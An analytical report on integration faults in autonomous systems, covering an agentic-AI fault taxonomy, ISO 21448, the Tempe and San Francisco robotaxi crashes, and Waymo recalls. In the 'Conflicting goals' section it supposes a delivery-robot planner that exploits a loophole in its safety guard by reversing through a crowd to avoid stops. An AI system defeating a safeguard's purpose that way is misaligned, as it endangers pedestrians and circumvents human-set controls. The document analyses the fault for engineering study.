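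For the cars, it is fair to say that the new model was not really better, since its developers had measured the wrong thing. But engineers who buy a distance model from a supplier usually see only the supplier's measure. The pedestrian result also shows that even a model that is better in the ways that matter can make the next model worse.

### Faults in agentic software

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, provide the broadest count of faults in software built around language models. They collected closed issue reports and merged pull requests (code changes the project accepted) from 40 popular Python projects for building agents. Filtering by keywords and then with a language model left 13,602 items. They randomly sampled 385 faults, drawing from each of the four project types in proportion to its share of the items. They read each fault and built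 their categories from these examples rather than from an existing taxonomy.

The taxonomy has 34 types of fault in 14 categories and four broader groups. The largest group is infrastructure, with 155 faults, followed by reasoning and control with 86, context and memory with 67, and tools and external services with 62. The largest category is managing dependencies and environments, with 72 faults.

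The table shows the five most common root causes as percentages of the 361 faults for which the study counts a cause. The levels in the third column are not part of the study.

| Root cause | Share | Nearest level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched data schemas | 28.0% | Mostly syntax | Wrongly converted missing values stopped the processing |
| Dependency drift | 21.9% | Dependency | A required library did not support Windows |
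| Complex state management | 14.1% | No single level | Two steps built the agent's state record with different fields |
| Unstable model interfaces | 11.6% | Syntax or dependency | OpenAI's client software no longer accepted a timeout setting |
| Errors that lose their context on the way | 8.0% | No single level | An exception reached the user without its origin |

The first two causes account for half of the total, and engineers knew both long before language models existed. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agentic failures "differ fundamentally" from those of traditional software. Their study has no conventional comparison group, and their table better supports the view that the lower-level faults are the same in kind. The mismatches do have a partly new source, because a language model's loosely structured output is often passed to a program that requires strict types.

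Shah and colleagues also looked for rules that link types of fault, symptoms and causes. A rule's confidence is the share of cases with the first feature that also have the second. Unsurprisingly, 26 of 28 dependency installation errors came from dependency drift, a confidence of 93%. More usefully, half of the cases of odd agent behaviour came from state management, which caused only 14% of faults overall. Among faults in structured data, 61% appeared as data and validation errors.

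Other rules suggest that faults spread between components. About 42% of faults in carrying out an agent's steps and 36% of faults in calling the model had the same symptom, a workflow that stopped while running. A developer who sees only the stopped workflow can't tell which component failed. However, the rules are based on one label each for type, symptom and cause, so they show which labels occur together, not how a fault spread. Shah and colleagues also caution against reading the rules as causal.

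The 145 practitioners surveyed rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average, and 84% said the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. Their suggested additions are more informative than these scores. They proposed adding outputs that are valid but logically wrong, agents that misunderstand each other's messages, workflows that wait forever for human approval, and agents that continue after finishing the task. Most of these faults occur above the level of syntax and dependencies.

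The sampling method helps to explain the gap. The study included only issues closed with evidence of a repair, a condition that a missing library meets much more easily than a model that occasionally misunderstands its task. The filters also removed reports that nobody could reproduce, and faults that depend on chance are often hard to reproduce. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications, where real users work with the combined parts. The study therefore probably overstates the share of lower-level faults. It also covers agents that act through software, so it provides little evidence about faults involving physical parts such as cameras and wheels, or surroundings such as pavements.

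### Defect classification for AI

Other researchers have extended Orthogonal Defect Classification, a method from 1992 that sorts each defect by several separate attributes, such as its type, its severity and the activity that exposed it, so that a team can see which phase of development needs attention. Its types already include interface, timing and packaging defects. *A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AIODC)* (Alannsary, 2025) adds an attribute with four values: data, learning (faults in training), thinking (faults in inference or decisions) and not related to AI. It also adds a new top level of severity, "catastrophic", and a list of quality characteristics specific to AI.

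Alannsary tested the classification on 42 defects from Keras, a library for building neural networks. Of these, 18 fell under learning, 14 under thinking and 2 under data, and the other 8 were unrelated to AI. All eight were familiar mistakes in using an interface, such as calling a function that the library no longer supports. Most of the 34 AI defects concern how developers built or trained a single model, for example with too few rounds of training, rather than how it fits with other parts. Only two, a missing preprocessing step and data in the wrong shape, are clearly relevant to integration.

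The severity ratings are also open to question. Nine defects count as catastrophic, and the example of irreversible damage is a wrong loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). A developer can normally correct the function and train again. The new attribute still helps direct a defect to the right team, but it would not help much with swapped colour channels, because the fault lies between the camera driver and the model, and the training and the model may both be correct.

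### Which of the five claims survive?

The kinds of integration fault mostly carry over to learned models. Mismatched schemas and drifting dependencies are the most common faults in the agentic sample, and a lost scale factor closely resembles a confusion of units. The main exception is a component that follows a format only most of the time. Conventional taxonomies describe the malformed message, but they assume it comes from a mistake that somebody can find and correct.

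Independent teams, unannounced updates and undocumented assumptions are as important a cause of integration faults as before. Training adds causes that nobody designed, such as when a model adjusts to another model's errors in ways that are hidden from developers.

The claim about frequency fails for language models that are told the output format only in the prompt. The best result in Verma's study was one malformed message in every thirty attempts, and a conventional program with a standard JSON library produces them less often than that. With constrained decoding, the rates may well be similar. There is still no fair comparison for dependency faults.

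A learned component makes the most difference to fault detection. Ordinary checks still quickly find a missing library or a malformed command, but they miss wrong normalisation, a changed image decoder or a degraded model at the provider, because nothing in the message is invalid. To catch these faults, engineers have to measure accuracy on the final hardware with labelled data, and repeat this after every change to any part that the model depends on.

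None of these studies measured harm in the field. A silent fault can last longer than one that stops the system, which gives it more time to do damage, but the amount of damage depends on what the rest of the system does with a wrong answer.

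## Which integration faults are specific to autonomy?

If software that reads medical scans marks a healthy patient as ill, a doctor can disagree before anyone operates. An autonomous system acts on its own conclusions, so it may have integration faults that older systems lack. A simple test of whether a fault is specific to autonomy is whether it could also occur in a system that makes no decisions of its own.

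A decision here means choosing what to do in a situation the designers did not fully anticipate. Thermostats, telephone exchanges and conventional autopilots follow fixed rules and settings, so they make no such decisions. A fault that has already occurred in one of these systems is therefore not specific to autonomy, though autonomy may make it more common or harder to detect.

Whether a fault counts as specific to autonomy depends on how broadly one describes it, so faults should be compared by mechanism, meaning what each part did and why the combination went wrong. The table lists six faults that look specific to autonomy, each with an older example that has a similar mechanism.

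| Fault | Older example | What autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|
| A part works outside its training conditions | Ariane 501's inertial reference system | The limits are harder to state, and the system has to notice them itself |
| One part's uncertainty does not reach the next, or the next misreads it | A chart display that ignores error margins | No person weighs the evidence before the system acts |
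| Parts have conflicting goals | Call blocking and call forwarding | Nobody can list all the possible actions in advance |
| Control passes badly between human and machine | Mode confusion in aircraft | People take over rarely, and in the hardest conditions |
| Separately designed systems interact | Strings of cars under adaptive cruise control | The behaviour is harder to model from outside |
| The function is not good enough for the situation | A smoke alarm that reacts to burnt toast | The function has to cope with an open environment |

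None of the six faults is new as a whole, but one narrower kind of goal conflict occurs only in systems that can choose.

### Parts outside their training conditions

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a program that finds tumours in medical images, but only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because its training data was limited. Suppose a hospital connects it to a records system that sends it scans from patients of all ages. Both programs meet their specifications, but the results for a 55-year-old are unreliable. This is a contextual fault, but a radiologist still makes every decision, so autonomy can't be the cause. Learning isn't essential either, since Ariane 501 failed in a similar way with ordinary code.

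The main difference is in the limits. Ariane's engineers could have compared a single number with the planned trajectory, but an autonomous system's limits often combine several conditions, such as visibility, daylight and speed, and some have no exact threshold. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work safely in rain but not in snow. A farmer on a tractor would see the weather change, but the robot has to recognise when it should stop as rain turns to sleet and then to snow.

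Sometimes engineers can only check a limit indirectly. In another example from the same guidance, a self-driving car isn't allowed to operate in rain above a certain intensity, and its engineers use the fast setting of the automatic wipers as a stand-in for that limit. This is cautious, because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit, but it makes the driving software depend on the wiper system. If the wiper supplier later raised the threshold for that setting because customers disliked the noise, the car might keep driving in rain it can't handle.

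### Uncertainty that gets lost between parts

Suppose the delivery robot's camera puts a pedestrian 10 metres away, with a typical error of 4 metres, and its laser scanner puts the same person 6 metres away, with a typical error of half a metre. If the planner receives both errors, and they are independent, it can weight each distance by the inverse of its squared error:

(10/4² + 6/0.5²) ÷ (1/4² + 1/0.5²) ≈ 6.1 metres

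If the message format has no field for errors, the planner may take the plain average, 8 metres, and put the person almost 2 metres too far away. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) write more generally, in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, that a system that ignores the uncertainty of its inputs will struggle when a doubtful input contradicts a reliable one. They add that AI systems routinely lack the statistical techniques designed to deal with this.

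A ship's chart display that averages two position estimates can have the same fault even though the captain makes every decision, so the fault is not specific to autonomy. Learned components, however, make it easier to misread uncertainty. Detectors usually attach a score to each object, but detections scored 0.9 are not necessarily correct nine times in ten. A planner that treats the score as a probability has a semantic fault.

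Decisions can also magnify a small uncertainty. Burton and McDermid (2023) warn in *Closing the gaps*, a report on the safety of automated driving, that uncertainty can accumulate from sensing through to action and cause sudden changes in behaviour. If the planner stops the robot whenever the score for a pedestrian exceeds 0.5, a score that flickers between 0.49 and 0.51 makes the robot stop and start repeatedly. A person reading the same score would probably wait for it to settle. Engineers can prevent the repeated stops with hysteresis, such as stopping the robot above 0.55 and restarting it only below 0.45.

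### Conflicting goals

An office has a heater that switches on below 22 degrees and a cooler that switches on above 20. At 21 degrees both run, as their settings require. Telephone engineers have long had the same problem, which they call feature interaction. In an example from Pretschner and Gregor, a caller who has blocked outgoing calls to a certain number rings somebody whose phone forwards all calls to that number. The exchange must either connect the call, which defeats the blocking, or refuse it, which defeats the forwarding.

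Engineers can search for such conflicts when the rules are fixed. An exchange with 50 features has 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs, which are tedious but possible to check. Checking combinations of three or more features would take much longer. A part that chooses its own actions is harder to check against the others because nobody has a complete list of what it might do.

A planner can also create a conflict between parts whose specifications are compatible. Suppose a safety guard stops a delivery robot whenever somebody is within a metre of its front. The planner's goal is to arrive on time with as few stops as possible. It finds that the guard does not react when the robot reverses, so it backs the robot through the crowd. The guard and the planner both meet their specifications, which do not contradict each other. The conflict arises because the planner compares alternatives and picks one that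 happens to defeat the guard's purpose.

This purpose fault is specific to systems that make choices, since a thermostat cannot exploit a loophole. The planner doesn't need to be a learned component, because a conventional search program could find the same loophole. People have always found loopholes too, such as taking a side street to avoid a speed camera, but here the fault is new in that it occurs between two parts of a machine. This argument is based on how planners work, not on a count of real cases, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

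A system that could change its own goals would be an even clearer case. Burton and McDermid prefer the word "automation" to "autonomy" partly because "autonomy" might suggest such a system. They think nobody should use one for safety-related tasks in an open environment, even if it were feasible, because engineers would also have to assure whatever goals it adopted.

### Handover between human and machine

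Many autonomous systems handle ordinary conditions themselves and pass control to a person when they reach their limits. The person therefore takes over rarely, with little recent practice, and usually when the task is difficult. According to Hawkins and colleagues, drivers have needed around 35 seconds to stabilise an autonomous car's steering after taking over. At 70 miles per hour, the car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

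Handing control to the crew too early can be as dangerous as handing it over too late. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that navigates by itself only where the channel is wide enough. If the system keeps control as the channel narrows, it may exceed its abilities. If it gives up control while the channel is still wide, the crew may not be ready. Where the channel's width varies, handovers could occur many times on one voyage, and each creates a risk that both the system and the crew will act as if they are in control, or that neither will.

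Aircraft had such faults long before engineers called anything autonomous. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One likely explanation is that the pilots meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which is much steeper. On this explanation, the autopilot made no decision of its own and the pilots mistook the units of the setting it followed, so the fault was semantic as well as a problem of handover.

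People may also take control when they should not. Hawkins and colleagues warn that an operator who does not understand why the machine is doing something may override it and make matters worse. This is not new either. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling water that automatic equipment had correctly turned on. An autonomous system's actions are often harder to interpret than a pump's, so such mistakes will probably be more common.

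Larwood and colleagues offer a method for finding handover and communication faults during design. It represents the person and the machine as two decision loops, in which each observes, orients itself, decides and acts, possibly at very different speeds. LaMonica and colleagues had introduced these paired loops in 2022. The new method adds a systematic search for failures, in five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do.
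2. Mark every point where they interact.
3. Compare each interaction with a general list of failure modes.
4. Adapt those failure modes to the particular system.
5. Trace the causes and effects of each failure through the diagram.

Two sets of questions help with the third step. The first covers whether the person uses the machine's output as the designer intended. The second covers the output itself, including its accuracy, its bias, whether it stays the same for the same input, and how it behaves near the limits of the conditions the machine was designed for.

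Larwood and colleagues apply the method to an imaginary airport where software recommends the order in which aircraft should land. One failure they consider is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. They find that the controller may then learn to ignore the software, or may follow it without understanding it. The causes they identify are unusual input data and a landing order that changes whenever the input changes slightly.

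The example shows how to use the method, but not whether it finds more faults than existing methods. The software in the example only makes recommendations, and a conventional scheduling program could confuse a busy controller in the same way. The method therefore mostly addresses old faults that become more likely as machines take over more of the work.

### Systems that nobody designed to work together

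The traffic jams caused by adaptive cruise control are the best-documented older example of unplanned interaction. A line of cars is string stable if a change in speed does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. Suppose each car amplifies a gradual change in the speed of the car ahead by 5%. If the first car slows by 2 km/h, the twentieth car behind it slows by 2 × 1.05²⁰ ≈ 5.3 km/h.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles of driving. They had no access to the manufacturers' control algorithms, so they fitted an equation with a time delay to each car's measured behaviour. By this analysis, all seven were string unstable. They confirmed the result for one model by driving several identical cars in a line.

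Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, studied a 2015 electric car that was string unstable at both its shortest and longest following distances. Their model showed that moderately long lines of these cars could still damp some disturbances. The same controller can amplify slow changes and reduce quick ones, so a short test that uses only quick changes might miss the instability.

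Cruise controllers of this kind follow a fixed rule and do not choose between courses of action, so unplanned interaction does not require autonomy. But the method that exposed it worked because one fairly simple linear equation could describe each car. A delivery robot's planner may choose to overtake, wait, turn back or give way, and no such equation could describe all of that. If robots from two companies meet at a narrow gap and each waits for the other, they deadlock, a fault programmers have known about for decades. It is just harder to predict when each company keeps its planner secret and updates it every month.

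### Functional insufficiency and the two car standards

A smoke alarm with nothing broken in it can still go off when somebody burns toast, because it can't distinguish toast from a house fire well enough. The car industry has a separate standard for hazards from such functional insufficiencies, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, including random hardware failures and faults in design or programming. It assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses what happens if the system deviates from it.

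ISO 21448 distinguishes insufficiencies of specification from insufficiencies of performance. If the specification for a cruise controller's following distance is incomplete, the car may drive too close to the one in front. If an emergency braking system performs insufficiently and mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, the car may brake for no reason. Either weakness stays hidden until a triggering condition, such as a particular sign on a particular road, activates it.

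Engineers may not know from the symptoms which standard applies. For example, a camera system might miss pedestrians because its developers never trained it on dark streets, or because somebody installed it with the wrong normalisation. The lack of training leaves the system with a functional insufficiency, while the wrong normalisation makes it deviate from its intended function and so belongs under ISO 26262. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they need different measures. The distinction is therefore partly about remedies, as in the taxonomy by Allsopp and colleagues, and does not prove that the faults are of a new kind.

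The scope of ISO 21448 is consistent with this. It covers emergency braking and simple driver assistance as well as fully automated driving. The safety of all these systems depends on interpreting the surroundings with complex sensors and algorithms. The standard excludes functions such as airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have trusted methods.

Insufficiencies in several parts can combine into an integration fault, even though none of them is one by itself. ISO describes a car that steers itself on motorways while the driver supervises and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if the car steers wrongly, the driver is inattentive, and the camera misses the inattention. If, for example, the steering sensors and the driver camera each have trouble in one hour out of 1,000, and the causes are independent, both have trouble in the same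 hour only once in a million hours. If low sun dazzles both at once, the figure could be close to once in 1,000 hours, and testing each part separately would not reveal the difference.

Burton and McDermid regard ISO 21448 as a significant extension of the older approach, but they note that it gives no guidance on setting numerical limits for the risk from unknown triggering conditions. Some of these conditions will always remain unknown, especially those that involve unusual combinations of surroundings and system states, so they also want systems that can handle unforeseen events. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

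### The missing specification

Most of these mechanisms are old, but engineers still have good reason to treat autonomy as a special problem because part of the specification is missing. Dstl explains that in a traditional system, requirements flow down from a short statement of what the system should do to precise statements of how each part should do it. Testers can check the precise requirements and use the connections between levels to draw conclusions about the whole system. In AI-based systems the flow is much less precise, so the separate pieces of evidence are harder to combine.

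Some requirements for autonomous systems do flow down precisely. Hawkins and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car must keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to react if it suddenly brakes. In a simplified version, both vehicles travel at speed *v*, the car takes time *t* to react, its own braking is at least *b*, and the vehicle in front brakes at no more than *B*. The car then needs a gap of

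*vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *v*²/2*B*

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1 second, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 20 + 40 − 25 = 35 metres. Engineers can turn this into requirements for the brakes and sensor range, but they still have to justify their braking assumptions.

The requirement "The robot shall detect pedestrians" is harder to break down because it doesn't specify whether a person in a wheelchair, a child in a dinosaur costume or a face on a poster counts as a pedestrian. The detector's developers partly answer this with labelled images, but engineers cannot prove that S1 ∧ S2 ⇒ S, in Pretschner and Gregor's notation, if S1 consists largely of images and some of S was never written down.

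Burton and McDermid call the difference between the intended and the specified function the semantic gap. They give three causes: the environment is complex and unpredictable, the system and its interactions with people and other machines are too, and the system takes over decisions from people without their understanding of the context. For example, a human courier would know not to push through a funeral procession without being told, but a robot avoids this only if someone anticipated the case or its training data happens to cover it.

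Missing specifications are not unique to autonomy, since Pretschner and Gregor also trace ordinary integration faults to them, such as a clash between XML and JSON. A single decision supplies the missing specification in that case. Hawkins and colleagues, however, consider it impossible to specify every operating scenario for an urban street because there are too many. Some scenarios therefore remain unspecified however carefully developers work, and the developers fill the gaps with their own assumptions, which may conflict.

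The gap also makes it harder to agree on what counts as a fault. If the robot stops for ten minutes in a crowded street, its safety team may consider that correct, but its customers may disagree. Burton and McDermid list such competing objectives, and different views of tolerable risk, among the sources of uncertainty in a specification. Engineers could settle the dispute about XML and JSON by themselves, but deciding when the robot should stop may also involve the city council.

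### Do the old lists of failures need new entries?

In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) added only one entry, "early function", to a list of failure modes commonly used in the car industry. The list already covered functions that are absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. They worked out how each of these seven entries applies to measured quantities, such as a distance, and to categories, such as a speed limit. If autonomy created many new kinds of failure, the list should have needed many new entries.

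They tried the extended list on a cruise control system that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic signs it recognises. Drivers of such cars have complained about missed signs and about harsh braking after the system read too low a limit, and the list covered both. Some entries did not apply, since a speed limit can be wrong but not "excessive" in the list's sense. The new entry, early delivery, is not specific to AI, because Avižienis and colleagues had already included it among their failures in 2004.

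This supports the view that the old categories still fit, but less strongly than it seems. The list sorts failures by their effect on a function, so even a failure with an entirely new cause would fit under an old entry. Traffic signs are also an easy case, because each country has a fixed set of speed limits. Burton and McDermid cite sign recognition as a task with less uncertainty than recognising pedestrians in a city.

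The approach also misses integration faults in which neither part has failed. Campean and colleagues treat a wrong input to a function as a failure of the function before it, which works for a misread sign but not for the delivery robot's six-field list.

Hawkins and colleagues make similarly small additions to HAZOP, a method that uses guidewords such as "more" and "less" to prompt engineers to think of deviations. For a detector, "more" might mean that it reports two objects where there is one. They suggest that autonomous systems may also need the guidewords "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The second is close to what Procter and Feiler call an undetectable value error, so engineers already had a similar concept, even though the guideword is new to HAZOP.

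### What the SACE guidance asks for

Since nobody can write the missing specification in full, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to write down as much of it as they can and prepare for the rest. They issued version 1.1 of their guidance, SACE, in July 2026. Its main changes concern verification, so the guidance on operating context and interactions is largely the same as in 2022.

Developers start by defining what the system will do autonomously, and when, where and under what conditions. These definitions can be too vague. An office robot's developers might list "walls" and forget that a laser scanner may not detect translucent ones. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too broad, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. But if developers list too many details, there will be too many combinations to analyse.

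They must also show that the system can recognise the boundary of these conditions, cross it safely, and follow a strategy for minimising risk outside it. Returning inside the boundary is often best, but not always possible. A submersible that has gone too deep can rise again, but a car in extreme weather can't change the weather.

Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to include interactions unrelated to the system's task, such as those with difficult terrain or unexpected passers-by. For each point where the system has to choose, developers then list every combination of what is really there, what the system's internal picture contains, and the available actions. If a robot may or may not have an object in its path, may or may not have detected it, and can continue, slow down, go round or stop, there are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations.

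This helps with integration because it separates errors in what the system perceives from errors in what it decides to do. A robot that hits an object it never detected has a problem in or before its detector, while one that hits an object on its own map has a problem after the detector. It also shows that caution can be dangerous, since a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may be hit from behind.

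With ten independent yes-or-no features instead of one, however, there are 4¹⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million, combinations to analyze. Developers have to choose which features to examine together, and they can easily leave out a combination that nobody expected to matter.

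## Does risk concentrate at the higher levels?

Combinations that nobody expected to matter are one reason to suspect that most of the danger in an autonomous system lies in context and purpose. The usual argument for this has three premises:

1. Engineers catch most lower-level faults before release.
2. They catch far fewer of the higher-level faults.
3. A higher-level fault that remains does at least as much harm as a lower-level one.

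The remaining risk at each level depends on how many faults there were to begin with, as well as on the share that engineers catch. The conclusion that most of the remaining risk is at the higher levels therefore doesn't quite follow. If engineers catch 98% of lower-level faults and 60% of higher-level ones, 2% and 40% remain. A system that started with more than 20 lower-level faults for every higher-level one would still have more lower-level faults after testing.

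### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a delivery robot has 100 integration faults before testing, 80 lower-level and 20 higher-level. With the same catch rates, 80 × 0.02 = 1.6 lower-level faults and 20 × 0.4 = 8 higher-level faults remain. Higher-level faults rise from 20% of the original total to 8 ÷ 9.6, or 83%, of the remainder. If every remaining fault does equal harm, they also account for 83% of the risk.

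If each remaining lower-level fault does ten times as much harm as a higher-level one, the lower-level faults count for 16 and the higher-level faults for 8, so the higher-level share of the risk falls to a third. The two levels carry equal risk when a lower-level fault does five times as much harm.

The result is also sensitive to the catch rate for lower-level faults, as the table shows. All the figures in the table are calculated from the same invented numbers.

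| Lower-level faults caught | Lower-level faults remaining | Higher-level share of risk if harm is equal | Higher-level share if lower-level faults do ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.8 | 91% | 50% |
| 98% | 1.6 | 83% | 33% |
| 95% | 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 90% | 8 | 50% | 9% |

A single disaster can produce a tenfold difference in average harm. If 99 lower-level faults each do as much harm as a typical higher-level fault, and the hundredth does 1,000 times as much, the lower-level faults average about 11 times the harm of a typical higher-level one. The same could happen among higher-level faults, so a handful of accidents is a poor guide to the average harm at either level.

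### How well do the premises hold?

The first premise is plausible, since type checks, schemas and continuous integration catch many lower-level faults with little effort. But engineers missed CrowdStrike's mismatched field counts, Starliner's wrong clock and the dependency bugs that users of ROS packages reported. None of the studies of robot software measured what share of all lower-level faults engineers catch before release. The share could be 98% or 90%, and in the example that difference determines whether higher-level faults account for most of the risk.

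The second premise rests more on reasoning than on data. To recognise a fault, a tester needs something to compare the system's behaviour with, and an autonomous system's specification is incomplete at the levels of context and purpose. However, engineers can sometimes make a higher-level fault harmless without repairing it. For example, a pedestrian detector that works only in daylight does no damage if the company stops deliveries at dusk.

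The third premise is the weakest. A lower-level fault usually acts the same way on every machine that runs the same software, which is why CrowdStrike's fault crashed millions of computers in one day. But many such faults stop the machine, and stopping is often fairly safe for a robot on a pavement. A higher-level fault usually leaves the machine running and acting on a wrong conclusion. Accident reports are useful here because investigators try to trace the harm to particular faults.

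### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a Volvo SUV killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with its own experimental driving system, which was in control, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point without a crosswalk. The last seconds went as follows, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board:

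1. The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle.
2. Over the next four seconds the classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions. It predicted that she would stay where she was or, when a label lasted a little longer, that she would travel along the next lane.
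3. At 1.2 seconds the system predicted a bicycle in the car's own lane and identified an emergency. As designed, it then held back from braking for one second, in which the car covered nearly 19 metres.
4. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Its designers had not programmed it to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe.
5. The car hit her at 39 mph.

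Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the system gave her no alert when the delay began. She had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors.

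The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies explained that both sets of radars used the same frequencies, so each would probably misinterpret the other's signals, and that the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent one. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so it may overstate how well the braking would have worked.

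### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

An analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) released in a filing to a state regulator, attributed the second movement to a wrong conclusion about the collision. Just before impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the relevant laser sensors, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The collision system therefore registered a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and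 could have stayed there, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the position.

The car finally stopped because a malfunction monitor detected that one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. The driving system never identified a person under the vehicle. Without that stop, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the accident. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) takes this as evidence that engineers must look beyond broken parts to functional insufficiencies. Koopman argues that mapping errors are inevitable, so a car has to be safe despite them. Koopman also argues that the robotaxi should have waited for its remote staff before moving again, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian who then disappeared. The staff connected within five seconds,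 but the car was already pulling over.

Koopman and Exponent emphasise different parts of the same calculation about the first impact. The car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit the woman. It could have avoided her if it had braked 0.78 seconds earlier, when she landed in its lane. Exponent adds that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. Both can be true, because a computer can react faster than a person. The software also had an earlier warning available. Almost five seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it compared each path only with the car's own.

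### Which levels were these faults at?

Neither investigation used the six levels. The table assigns each contributing fault to the nearest one.

| Accident | Contributing fault | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Two sets of radars used the same frequencies | Connection |
| Tempe | The brake module could not rank competing commands | Dependency |
| Tempe | A new label erased the record of the pedestrian's movement | Meaning or dependency |
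| Tempe | The design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Context |
| Tempe | The design needed an attentive operator, and she was distracted | Context |
| Tempe | The system delayed braking without alerting the operator | Purpose |
| San Francisco | The map had a lane edge wrongly labelled | Meaning |
| San Francisco | The sensors could not properly locate a person so close to the car | Context |
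| San Francisco | The planner ignored possible collisions between other road users | Context |
| San Francisco | The car pulled over although someone might be underneath | Purpose |

Six of the ten are at the higher levels, two at the lower levels, and two involve the disputed level of meaning. These assignments can be uncertain, as the third row shows. The fault there could be classed as semantic, because one part of the software treated a changed label as a better identification of the same object and another treated it as a new object. It could also be classed as a dependency fault, because the prediction software needed a record and didn't receive it.

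The count supports the claim that higher-level faults do serious harm, but it understates the importance of the lower-level faults in Tempe. If the radars and brake commands had been compatible, Volvo's braking might have been active, and according to Volvo's simulation it would probably have prevented the death. Uber made that braking available during automated driving after the crash, which was a much smaller job than teaching the system to predict the path of anyone who might cross a road. The easiest way for a company to reduce a high-level risk is therefore sometimes to repair a low-level fault.

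Uber's engineers also knew about the incompatibility and dealt with it by switching off a safety function without fully replacing it. Someone who sees that decision as the real fault would move the first two rows of the table up to the level of purpose.

### What recalls of driverless cars show

Recalls cover behaviour that companies found in ordinary service, even if it injured nobody. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, issued at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, and all five concern how its cars responded to situations on the road.

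In the first case, cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights sometimes drove on before the lights went off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator. In May 2026, Waymo issued a recall because, according to NHTSA (2026), its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water. An empty car had encountered an impassable flooded stretch of road in April.

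The June recall concerned closed motorways. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones six times in April, five of them on the same day. Seven more cases followed in San Francisco in May. American Bazaar (2026) reported that, according to the regulator, the system may have either failed to detect the closure signs or given priority to avoiding other hazards. The first would be a contextual fault and the second a purpose fault, but the car's behaviour looks the same from outside in both cases.

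Two more recalls followed in November, covering all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and the other was again for closed motorway lanes. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that cars entered closed lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated its software to reduce the problem. A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

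The school bus problem may also have continued after the fix. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes an inquiry the regulator began in November 2026. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said its corrected software was fully deployed.

These cases suggest that a higher-level fault can remain after it is caught. The numerical example assumes that every caught fault is removed. If half of the repairs to higher-level faults failed, 14 of the 20 would remain instead of 8, and with equal harm their share of the risk would rise from 83% to 90%. A missing field is usually easier to repair permanently, because the developer can check every message against the corrected rule, whereas no check covers all the ways a road crew might close a lane.

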